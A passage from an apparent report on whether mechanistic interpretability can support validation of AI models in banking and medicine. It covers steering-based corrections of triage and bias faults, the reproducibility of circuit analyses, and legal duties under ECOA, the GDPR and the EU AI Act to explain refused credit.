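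A proof also needs an exact statement of what the model is supposed to do. This is easy to write for a model that picks the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write down the correct decision for every possible mortgage applicant. A bank would probably have to prove something narrower, for example that changing the applicant's name never changes the decision.

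## Can a fault found inside a model be corrected there?

Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, sound validation shows whether a model needs corrective action. The duty is firmer for medical device makers, who must use their quality systems to correct the causes of faults and confirm that each correction works without making the device less safe.

If steering can change a model's decisions, a bank or device maker could correct a fault by steering the model every time it runs, instead of retraining it.

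### Four attempts to correct a triage model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on clinical triage, the task of identifying patients who need urgent action. They used 400 short cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real messages by patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged the cases and found hazards in 144, including anaphylaxis, suicide risk, drug interactions and privacy problems.

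Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Steerling-8B, which passes part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 hazards (35%). But a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The activations seemed to contain the information needed to detect hazards, so the researchers tried four ways to get the models to use it.

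With Steerling, Basu and colleagues chose 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard and set them to fixed values. With Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and set its 20 most hazard-related features to the levels typical of hazards that Qwen had caught. For the other two methods, they subtracted Qwen's average activations on the hazards it missed from its average on those it caught, and added the resulting direction while the model wrote its answer. They call one of these two methods activation patching, but both are steering and use the same formula at adjacent layers.

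| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: "patching" at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: "patching" at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
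| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written cases. Editing Steerling's hazard concepts lost more correct detections than it gained and did no better than editing random concepts. The best result came from switching the hazard concepts off, the opposite of what one would expect if the model relied on them to detect hazards. Almost all of the concepts were already close to zero, so the edit may have had little effect, and the result may mostly reflect randomness in the model's answers.

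At best, steering raised the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80, about 56% of the total. The direction probably mattered, because steering in a random direction at strength 5 corrected 3 misses but lost 9 correct detections. The researchers ran out of computing time before repeating this comparison at strength 10.

### How much of the triage result survives

The scoring was the study's weakest part. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". But the prompt described a care coordinator passing on a patient's message, so Qwen often advised the coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider, and the program did not count that advice. When Basu and colleagues refined the scoring, the number of hazards Qwen was credited with catching rose from 65 to 105 (73%), which means it had caught about half of the 79 hazards first scored as missed.

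They argue that the scoring did not bias the comparison because it affected steered and unsteered answers equally. This is doubtful, because they built the steering direction from the difference between caught and missed hazards. If half of the misses were really catches, the direction may partly represent a style of wording. Steering could then change "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" and be scored as a correction, although the advice was the same.

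Basu and colleagues' headline finding is a gap of 53 percentage points between the information inside the model and its output. They subtracted Qwen's sensitivity of 45% from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%, but the two measures are not comparable because only sensitivity depends on a threshold. A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy of 96%, which means about 15 errors in 400 cases. The probe therefore detected between about 90% of hazards, if all 15 errors were missed hazards, and 100%, if none were. Qwen detected 73% under the better scoring, so the gap is between 17 and 27 points.

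The probe may also have learned to detect something other than danger. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the physician-written half, so a classifier that only distinguished physicians' prose from patients' messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better, but its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first of Qwen's 28 layers, where the model has barely begun to process the text. Much of what the probe detected may therefore be vocabulary. Testing it separately on each half would help determine whether it detects danger itself.

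Other weaknesses make the edits look better than they were. The researchers tested the steering direction on the same hazards they had used to build it. They also measured its effects only on hazards, so the results don't show how many harmless cases it turned into false alarms. An edit that made Qwen recommend a doctor more often, whether or not there was a hazard, would also correct misses.

However, the researchers may not have tested sparse autoencoders fairly. They trained theirs on only the 400 cases, far less text than researchers normally use, and about 1,455 of its features were active at once, which is not very sparse. Oddly, no answer changed category under any condition, including one with random features. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the edit, but a validator would first want proof that the edit had reached the activations.

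These problems do not change the practical conclusion that neither a very good probe nor 3,695 features statistically linked to hazards led to a reliable correction. However, results from two small models and one task are not enough to support the broader suggestion that this is a fundamental limit of steering.

### Why detecting a fault may not help to correct it

Another experiment avoids the scoring problem by using questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could perfectly separate real from invented names in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. But when they steered the model with the average difference between the two groups, it made up more answers. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times did not make the model refuse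 more often.

The model may make little use of a detection direction when choosing what to write. Galeone and colleagues had more success when they tilted a detection direction 15 degrees toward one that promotes refusals. The model then refused 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented ones. It also wrongly refused 1.8% of questions about real things.

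Editing Gemma's activations completely corrected a formatting fault. The model habitually wrapped its data output in unwanted code markers, and an edit less than 1% as large as the activations removed them from every answer while leaving the arithmetic correct. None of 100 edits in random directions had this effect. Formatting is separate from content, so the edit did not need to improve the model's judgment.

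The fault may also lie in the format of the question. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on the same 60 triage cases in multiple-choice and free-text form. Free text raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered a larger model's by 10. Urgency was equally readable from the models' activations on the case text in both formats, but harder to read at the point where the model chose a letter. A hospital that found such a fault could rewrite the prompt instead of changing the activations.

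### Edits that reduced bias

The best evidence for internal edits comes from a study of hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview candidates whose resumes differed only in signals of race or gender. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favor of Black and female candidates, despite the same instructions.

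The researchers then edited four open-weight models. For race, they found the direction u that separates the average activations of the two groups, and changed each activation v as follows:

v_edited = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u has length 1, v·u is the activation's position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the groups' averages. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, the edit puts every candidate at 3 on that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender, at every layer and every position in the text.

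The edit always brought the difference in interview rates below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The researchers had found the directions using artificial examples, but the edit also worked on real resumes. It even worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, such as Morehouse, a historically Black college. These results on new cases are much stronger evidence than a test on the cases used to build the edit.

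The side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3-12B, the model in the mortgage study. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by up to 1.8%. In early trials, a cruder edit that set the race and gender directions to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

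Removing an influence is probably easier than adding a skill. The hiring edit only had to stop the model from using race, whereas the triage edit had to make it recommend urgent action for the right patients and no others. Karvonen and Marks also measured an average, which can hide changes in individual decisions. As in the mortgage study, a model can have nearly equal approval rates and still decide some matched pairs differently. A bank that edits a lending model should therefore count those pairs as well as compare the rates.

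Results in medicine are weaker. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) asked a small Gemma model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, and 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes cut the share to 64%, and switching off a sparse autoencoder feature related to Black identity cut it to 46%. But the same approach was less successful on more realistic tasks, such as assessing risk from a patient's notes.

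Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, show that an edit can leave general ability intact and still go wrong. They gave small models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and found the neurons (single positions within a layer) whose activations changed most. They then permanently zeroed up to 40 of these neurons. Llama-3.2-1B kept on average 99.5% of its scores on general tests.

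Removing neurons had an erratic effect on bias. The benchmark gives one score for stereotyped answers to questions whose text leaves the answer open, and another for questions whose text supplies it. Removing five neurons linked to religion cut the first score from 5.3% to 3.7% but raised the second from 3.7% to 4.6%. Removing 40 raised both above 6.5%. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, removing 20 neurons cut the first score from 6.0% to 1.5% and the second from 3.8% to −1.7%, which means the model's answers to the second type of question now leaned against the stereotype.

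When Martra and colleagues removed the same five neurons, a police officer's threat to a Black man softened in one story, but hatred of a Latino family appeared in another. They explain that they had ranked neurons by how strongly they responded, without checking whether each one increased or reduced bias.

### What an edited model would have to pass

An institution should treat an edited model as a new version, however small the edit. The Federal Reserve's guidance bases the timing of validation on how often and how extensively a model changes, and *Fairness Pruning* shows that removing a few neurons can greatly change a model's behavior.

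The first test should use cases that were not used to find the fault or build the edit. The validator should count the errors corrected and the new errors introduced, in both harmless and hazardous cases. For the hospital that receives 9,800 routine messages, each percentage point added to the false alarm rate would mean 98 more alarms for its nurses. The validator should also weight corrected and new errors by severity, because one newly missed case of anaphylaxis could matter more than several corrected privacy problems.

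Showing that an edit does little damage takes a large sample. Basu and colleagues' best edit lost 4 of 65 correct detections, which is consistent with a true loss rate of about 2% to 15%. A validator would need to test an edit on about 300 correct detections, with none lost, to be 95% confident that it loses fewer than 1% of them.

The validator should also compare the edit with a random direction of the same length and with a plain written instruction. If the instruction works as well, the institution has little reason to edit the activations. Tests of general ability are necessary but should not be the only check for side effects. In one of Martra and colleagues' models, removing neurons linked to age changed its religious bias scores, so a lender that edits out race should also retest for gender and age.

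Good outputs after an edit don't prove that the cause of the fault is gone. Fuentes and Mueller found differences between demographic groups inside models whose outputs showed none. A validator could train a fresh probe on the edited model to see whether race is still readable in later layers, and then test realistic prompts that might bring the bias back. The software that runs the model must also apply the edit every time, which is easy to overlook when a bank moves to a new server or a vendor updates the model. A US device maker could describe the edit and its tests in a predetermined change control plan, if the FDA agreed.

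### Other ways to correct the fault

If a model ranks patients well but recommends too few for urgent care, the simplest correction is to change the threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examined earlier tests in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, ranked the same cases well. Every model in the paper's main comparison had an AUROC of at least 0.95.

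The right threshold depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary referral. If it is k times as bad, the model should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1 / (1 + k), which is about 9% when k is 10. When Yamin and colleagues stated a ratio of 5 or 10 in the prompt, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary referrals did not increase.

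The main test had only 64 emergencies, apparently 16 variations on each of four cases. In a wider set that also counted less clear-cut cases as emergencies, the gain was about 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. Some small models barely responded to the stated penalties. A hospital can instead ask the model for a probability and apply the threshold outside it, using cases its own clinicians have reviewed. Either method works without access to the weights, and the hospital can see how many false alarms it accepts in return for fewer misses. Neither method helps when the model mistakenly ranks a patient as low risk.

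Retraining can correct that kind of error. If the chest X-ray network relies on the scanner's label, the maker can retrain it on images with the label covered. Retraining requires at least as much revalidation as an edit because it changes weights throughout the network, but device makers and regulators already know how to test a retrained model. Basu and colleagues suggest that retraining may succeed where steering failed, though they did not try it.

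Basu and colleagues recommend using the probe to flag answers for human review instead of steering the model. A mistaken flag then wastes a nurse's time but doesn't change the model's answer. The benefit depends on what happens after the flag. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares three automatic responses to a probe that detects errors in a model's working. Only one never made a correct answer wrong. The other two, including prompting the model again, fixed wrong answers and ruined correct ones at similar rates.

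To reduce bias, a lender can often remove the applicant's name before the model reads the application. This is cheaper than editing the model's internals and easier to explain to an examiner. It fails when other details reveal race, as college affiliations did in the hiring study. An internal edit is most useful then, provided the lender has the model's weights and can show on its own applications that the edit works better than an instruction to the model.

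## Would two validators reach the same finding?

Anyone who cites a finding about a model's internals to approve the model or justify editing it should expect someone else to check the finding. That person might be a colleague providing effective challenge at a US bank, or a notified body's reviewer for a medical device sold in the EU. The check is useful only if a second competent analyst, starting from the same model, would reach a compatible result or could explain the difference.

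In much ordinary validation, two validators would easily reach the same finding. If both count how many borrowers defaulted among those the model gave a 2% chance of default, they will get the same number. They may choose different benchmark models, but each can run the other's. A claim about a circuit depends on many more choices, most of which have no agreed right answer.

### One model, 15,840 analyses

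Mahale measured how much these choices matter in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the keys to", where the correct answer is "Anna".

The study varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- how to rank the model's connections by importance
- what to substitute for a connection's activation when removing it
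- how to alter the prompts for comparison
- how to measure whether a circuit works
- where to set the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- how to word the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to use

Each choice had between two and seven options, all from published software, and combining the options gave 18,480 possible analyses. One of the seven ranking methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

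Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file under Annex IV of the EU AI Act. Each statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale wrote the rules as code and committed to them before the main run, so nobody could adjust the wording afterward to make the results agree.

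Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of the analyses, was that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers. The next most common, given by 28.5%, was that it was sparse and in the late layers. Mahale points out that these two statements contradict each other. Mahale also tried statements about which part of the input mattered, meant for a person affected by a decision. Even when only two such statements were possible, 39.5% of pairs of analyses differed.

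### How much of the disagreement is about size

Mahale then tested whether some single choice was causing the disagreement.

| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 | 73.2% |
| Same measure of whether the circuit works | 59.4% |
| Size removed from the statement | 57.3% |
| Size removed from the statement, and circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Random circuits under the same two conditions | 38.2% |

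Agreeing on how to measure whether a circuit works helped more than standardizing any of the other six choices. Using the same random sample of prompts made almost no difference.

Circuit size, which results from these choices, mattered most. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, so 18% of all pairs compared one of each. Two circuits this different in size can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the small one lies entirely inside the large one. Mahale's finding that the median pair shared only 4% of its connections is therefore less striking than it sounds. The findings about early and late layers may also contradict each other less than they seem to, because a few connections in the late layers could be the last step of a longer process that begins in the early ones. But a reviewer who received only the two statements could not know this.

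The 27.1% figure is harder to dismiss, and it averages very different results. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, but random circuits that large also agreed with one another, so the agreement means little. At every size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed. Still, circuits found by analysis agreed more often than random circuits of equal size, so the methods are detecting something real about the model.

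The study is limited by having one author, one task and one small, old model. The threshold also removed almost no circuits under one measure of circuit quality but 78% under another, so a measure that should have supplied a quarter of the results supplied 52%. The rules for writing statements are open to dispute too. Moving the boundaries between size classes changed the headline figure only slightly, to between 70% and 77%, but a provider might never describe its model by layer and size. Mahale has committed to a plan for repeating the study on Pythia-160m, a similarly small model with a different architecture, but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared since.

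### A pass mark for agreement

Mahale calls the share of pairs that disagree the flip rate. If N analyses produce several different claims, and n is the number that produced a particular claim, then:

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all claims) / N(N − 1)

Suppose ten analysts study a lender's model. Six conclude that it handles missed payments in the early layers, three say the late layers and one says the middle. The ten analysts form 45 pairs. In 15 pairs both say early, and in 3 both say late. The other 27 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 27/45, or 0.6.

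Mahale calls a claim "filable" if the share of analyses behind the most common claim is at least 1 − α, where α is the amount of disagreement the reviewer will tolerate. In the example that share is also 0.6, so the claim fails if the reviewer requires 0.8. Mahale's own share was 0.411, which failed at all three levels tested (0.8, 0.9 and 0.95).

The provider would have to list every defensible setting with a citation for each, publish the rules it uses to derive claims from circuits, and report how many analyses it discarded. This approach is attractive partly because the regulator wouldn't have to decide which settings are right.

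But a threshold of 0.8 is low. If eight of ten analysts agree and the other two share a different view, the claim passes even though 36% of pairs disagree. At 0.95, with 19 analysts against one, 10% of pairs disagree. The provider also draws up the list of options, so it could leave out the ones that give awkward results. Passing the test is therefore less informative than failing it, especially since analysts who share a flawed method can all make the same mistake.

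### When more than one explanation fits

Two analysts can also disagree because more than one explanation fits everything they can observe. For example, a network might flag a payment when exactly one of two security checks succeeds. It could detect that at least one check succeeded and then exclude the cases where both did. Or it could detect "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately and flag either. Both methods give the right answer for all four combinations of check results. If the network contains the parts for both, the two analysts could find different working circuits.

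Researchers call this non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not single out one explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Maxime Méloux and others trained very small networks on logic problems like this one and listed every possible explanation. They found several error-free circuits and several interpretations of each, and both numbers increased as the networks grew.

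Makou and colleagues studied how five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They tested groups of words that differed in how common they were and extracted 75 circuits, including three for each model and word group. Even within one word group, two circuits from the largest model shared only 39% of their connections on average.

The circuits nevertheless seemed to do the same thing. Connections found only in one word group's circuits improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

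A validator who finds a different circuit from a colleague's should therefore test each circuit on the other's data before concluding that they disagree. The two should also agree on a test method. One common method keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the analyst did not select. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so two validators using different methods could disagree about whether the same circuit works.

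To address the objection that different circuits may be equivalent, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, roughly what chance would produce given their accuracy. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. However, the smallest ones were right only about half the time, so a careful analyst might not have filed them. The largest were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so they differed mainly in their rare errors. Makou and colleagues compared average accuracy, which can be the same even when circuits make different mistakes.

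The tools may also account for some of the disagreement. Mahale used fast methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. In Makou and colleagues' tests on their larger models, circuits from one such method, EAP-IG, recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower method that removes connections one at a time, recovered 79% to 99%.

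### Different data, different circuit

Some disagreement is ordinary sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets by resampling the same prompts and extracted a circuit from each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits shared 56% of their connections on average. The two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters, gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small, so circuits from the much larger models that banks use may be even less stable.

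The instability begins with individual connections. When the researchers calculated each connection's effect exactly, it typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. With a fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average. Small differences in the data can therefore change which connections are included in the circuit. Changing the settings could alter the circuit even more. For one task, the circuit from one combination of settings overlapped by only 9% with the most typical circuit.

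These figures partly reflect how small the circuits were. In one of the Llama models, they had between 3 and 33 connections, and two seven-connection circuits that share six connections overlap by only 75%. On two of the three tasks, that model's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% to 80% of prompts. A validator should reject circuits like these because they don't match the model, even if they are stable.

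Better methods can reduce sampling error. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) refined EAP-IG, and the circuits they found were at least as consistent from sample to sample as the original method's, and often more so. But they also found that the model used different circuits for differently worded prompts. When GPT-2 small had to match verbs to their subjects, the sentence patterns fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections.

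More data would not remove that kind of disagreement, because both circuits are real. If one validator tests a lending model on tidy summaries and another tests it on loan officers' notes, each could correctly describe what the model does with the text they used. Their findings would be compatible only if both validators specified which text their findings cover. Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since there are endless ways to word a loan application.

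### Three accounts of one small network

Conflicting explanations can also survive peer review. Lan and colleagues base much of their case for auditing on three papers about a tiny network that learned to combine shuffles. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network had to name the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so researchers could test all 14,400 pairs.

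In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the two matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded instead that the neurons sort shuffles into groups, such as all those that put a certain card in a certain position, and that the network finds the answer by ruling groups out. They found that most of the earlier evidence fit their account equally well, and they could not replicate the rest.

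They supported their account with causal interventions. For example, they predicted that the network would fail if they swapped the values it uses to represent the first and second shuffles. When they did, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 1%. Even so, they wrote that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had identified real properties of the neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. They trained 100 networks and tested the explanations by turning them into proofs of a network's minimum accuracy, using the method that Gross and colleagues had developed for very small transformers. The explanation based on groups could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for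 any network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half did not fit their explanation.

A guarantee of 0% may only mean that an explanation is incomplete. The causal interventions raise a more serious problem for validators. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated them on a network that they knew did not rely on sorting shuffles into groups, and got similar results. A validator who only repeated the published interventions could therefore have confirmed an explanation that was wrong for the network being tested. Replication is much more informative when the test would give different results under rival explanations.

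The third paper came out about 20 months after the first. The researchers had a network with one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians fully understand, and they could check every input. A bank validating a fraud model has none of these advantages and usually has less time.

### Benchmarks, reporting rules and continuous review

Shared benchmarks could help validators choose the same tools. MIB, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark published in 2025, compares circuit-finding methods on common tasks. According to Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on it. But EAP-IG's circuits varied a lot in Méloux and colleagues' tests, so a high rank doesn't mean two people using the method will agree. In Mahale's study, the flip rate was still 70% when everyone used the same ranking method.

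Validators also need to agree on how good an explanation has to be. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. It suggests statisticians could develop a measure of how much of a model's behavior a circuit accounts for, similar to R² in regression.

Some reporting rules would be useful even without that measure. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to justify their settings, show how the circuit changes when the intervention changes, and report the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their tests.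 But repetition can take a lot of computing time. Their extractions took about 736 GPU hours, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing a finding after publication. They could attach failed replications, criticisms and partial results that would never become papers. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines, and software would track the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption later proved false, anyone following the claim would receive a warning. This would suit model risk management because a bank may rely on a finding for years after its validator reads the paper.

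Other fields offer precedents. Biologists have agreed on the minimum information that a report of a gene-activity experiment must contain, and medical researchers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain the evidence from studies is. Lan and colleagues expect some researchers to object that standards will stifle a young field, and answer that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also address the objection that a method is good enough if it works in practice, replying that someone still has to define "works" and test it on realistic cases.

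The proposed platform has no community of users yet, and Lan and colleagues say nobody should rely on an audit system like this until people have tested and refined it. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor.

An institution can apply some of these ideas now. Two validators could choose their settings separately before seeing any results, run each other's analyses, and file all their results, including the failures. They would probably agree more easily on a measured effect, such as how many diagnoses change when they remove the scanner information, than on which layers contain the circuit. They would still have to agree on what should replace the activations they remove.

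## Can it supply the reasons owed to a refused borrower or a patient?

Validation assesses how a model performs across many cases, but a refused borrower wants to know about her own, so evidence that satisfies a validator may be of no use to her. A model could predict defaults accurately for 50,000 applicants while the lender's letters gave hundreds of them the wrong reason. A lender could also give the correct reason for a refusal made by a model that predicts defaults poorly.

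### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also entitled refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. It isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score.

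Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The notice can say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

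Mechanistic interpretability mostly addresses how and why a factor affected a decision, which the law does not require the lender to disclose. The law does require that the stated factor actually contributed to the refusal, and evidence from inside the model might help verify that.

For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both calculate a shortfall for each factor:

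shortfall = average points on the factor − applicant's points on the factor

The lender reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, taken over either all applicants or only those who scored at or just above the pass mark. On a scorecard that adds up separate points for each factor, SHAP gives the same figures as the all-applicant version with the sign reversed, provided it treats the factors as independent. The commentary requires any alternative method to give "substantially similar" results. A lender would struggle to show this for its own method with a language model, which doesn't assign separate points to each factor.

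A general-purpose language model may not count as a credit scoring system, because Regulation B treats a system as "judgmental" unless it was statistically derived from a sample of applicants. The reasons given under a judgmental system must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, which is a hard test to apply when no person reviewed the file. If a lender combines scoring with a judgmental review, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both if her score fell in a gray area between them.

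### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars applying these rules to AI. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender that doesn't understand its own model cannot use that as a defense. A note adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

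In the second, Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms when those reasons are not accurate or specific (CFPB, 2024). For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of her spending would probably need to describe the behavior in more detail than "purchasing history" (CFPB, 2023).

Lenders must still give accurate reasons after the circulars' withdrawal, because the circulars mainly applied the Act, the regulation and the commentary, which still require them. The NCLC, a consumer law group that campaigns for borrowers, also argues that the law has not changed, and that lawyers can still cite the CFPB's old reasoning for its persuasive value. The clearest loss is the note about validating post-hoc explanations. A court could still infer that requirement from the duty to be accurate, but no federal agency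 now states it explicitly.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

ECOA prohibits lenders from treating applicants worse because of race, sex, marital status and certain other characteristics. For decades, Regulation B also recognized disparate-impact claims, in which a neutral policy harms one group more than others without a legitimate business justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, ended that recognition. The agency holds that the Act does not authorize such claims. It notes that the Act, unlike some other discrimination laws, has no language about effects, but acknowledges that congressional reports from the 1970s supported the claims.

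The Supreme Court has never decided the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), gives the effective date as July 21, 2026 and says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). A civil rights group's suit is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. No court appears to have ruled yet.

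The change also means that ECOA, as the CFPB now interprets it, no longer gives lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives. In a disparate-impact case, a policy with a good business purpose can still be unlawful if another policy would serve that purpose with less disparity. Before the change, this gave lenders a reason to train several versions of a model and look for one that was about as accurate but had a smaller gap between groups.

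Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court recognized in 2015. State law may also expose them to such claims. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) describes guidance from 14 attorneys general who intend to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender could therefore face a legal challenge whether or not it considers racial outcomes when choosing a model.

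With disparate impact weakened, more depends on whether a model uses a protected characteristic. Internal evidence bears directly on that question but can be hard to interpret. In the mortgage study, for example, the model's internal state differed by race even though its approvals barely did.

### The EU's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

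These rules can apply even when a lender buys a score from another company and has an employee make the final decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, named after a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the agency has duties too.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims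 a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

A circuit diagram would probably fail this test for the same reason a formula does. It could still help the lender check whether its simpler explanation describes the procedure "actually applied".

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a loan officer approves the model's recommendation.

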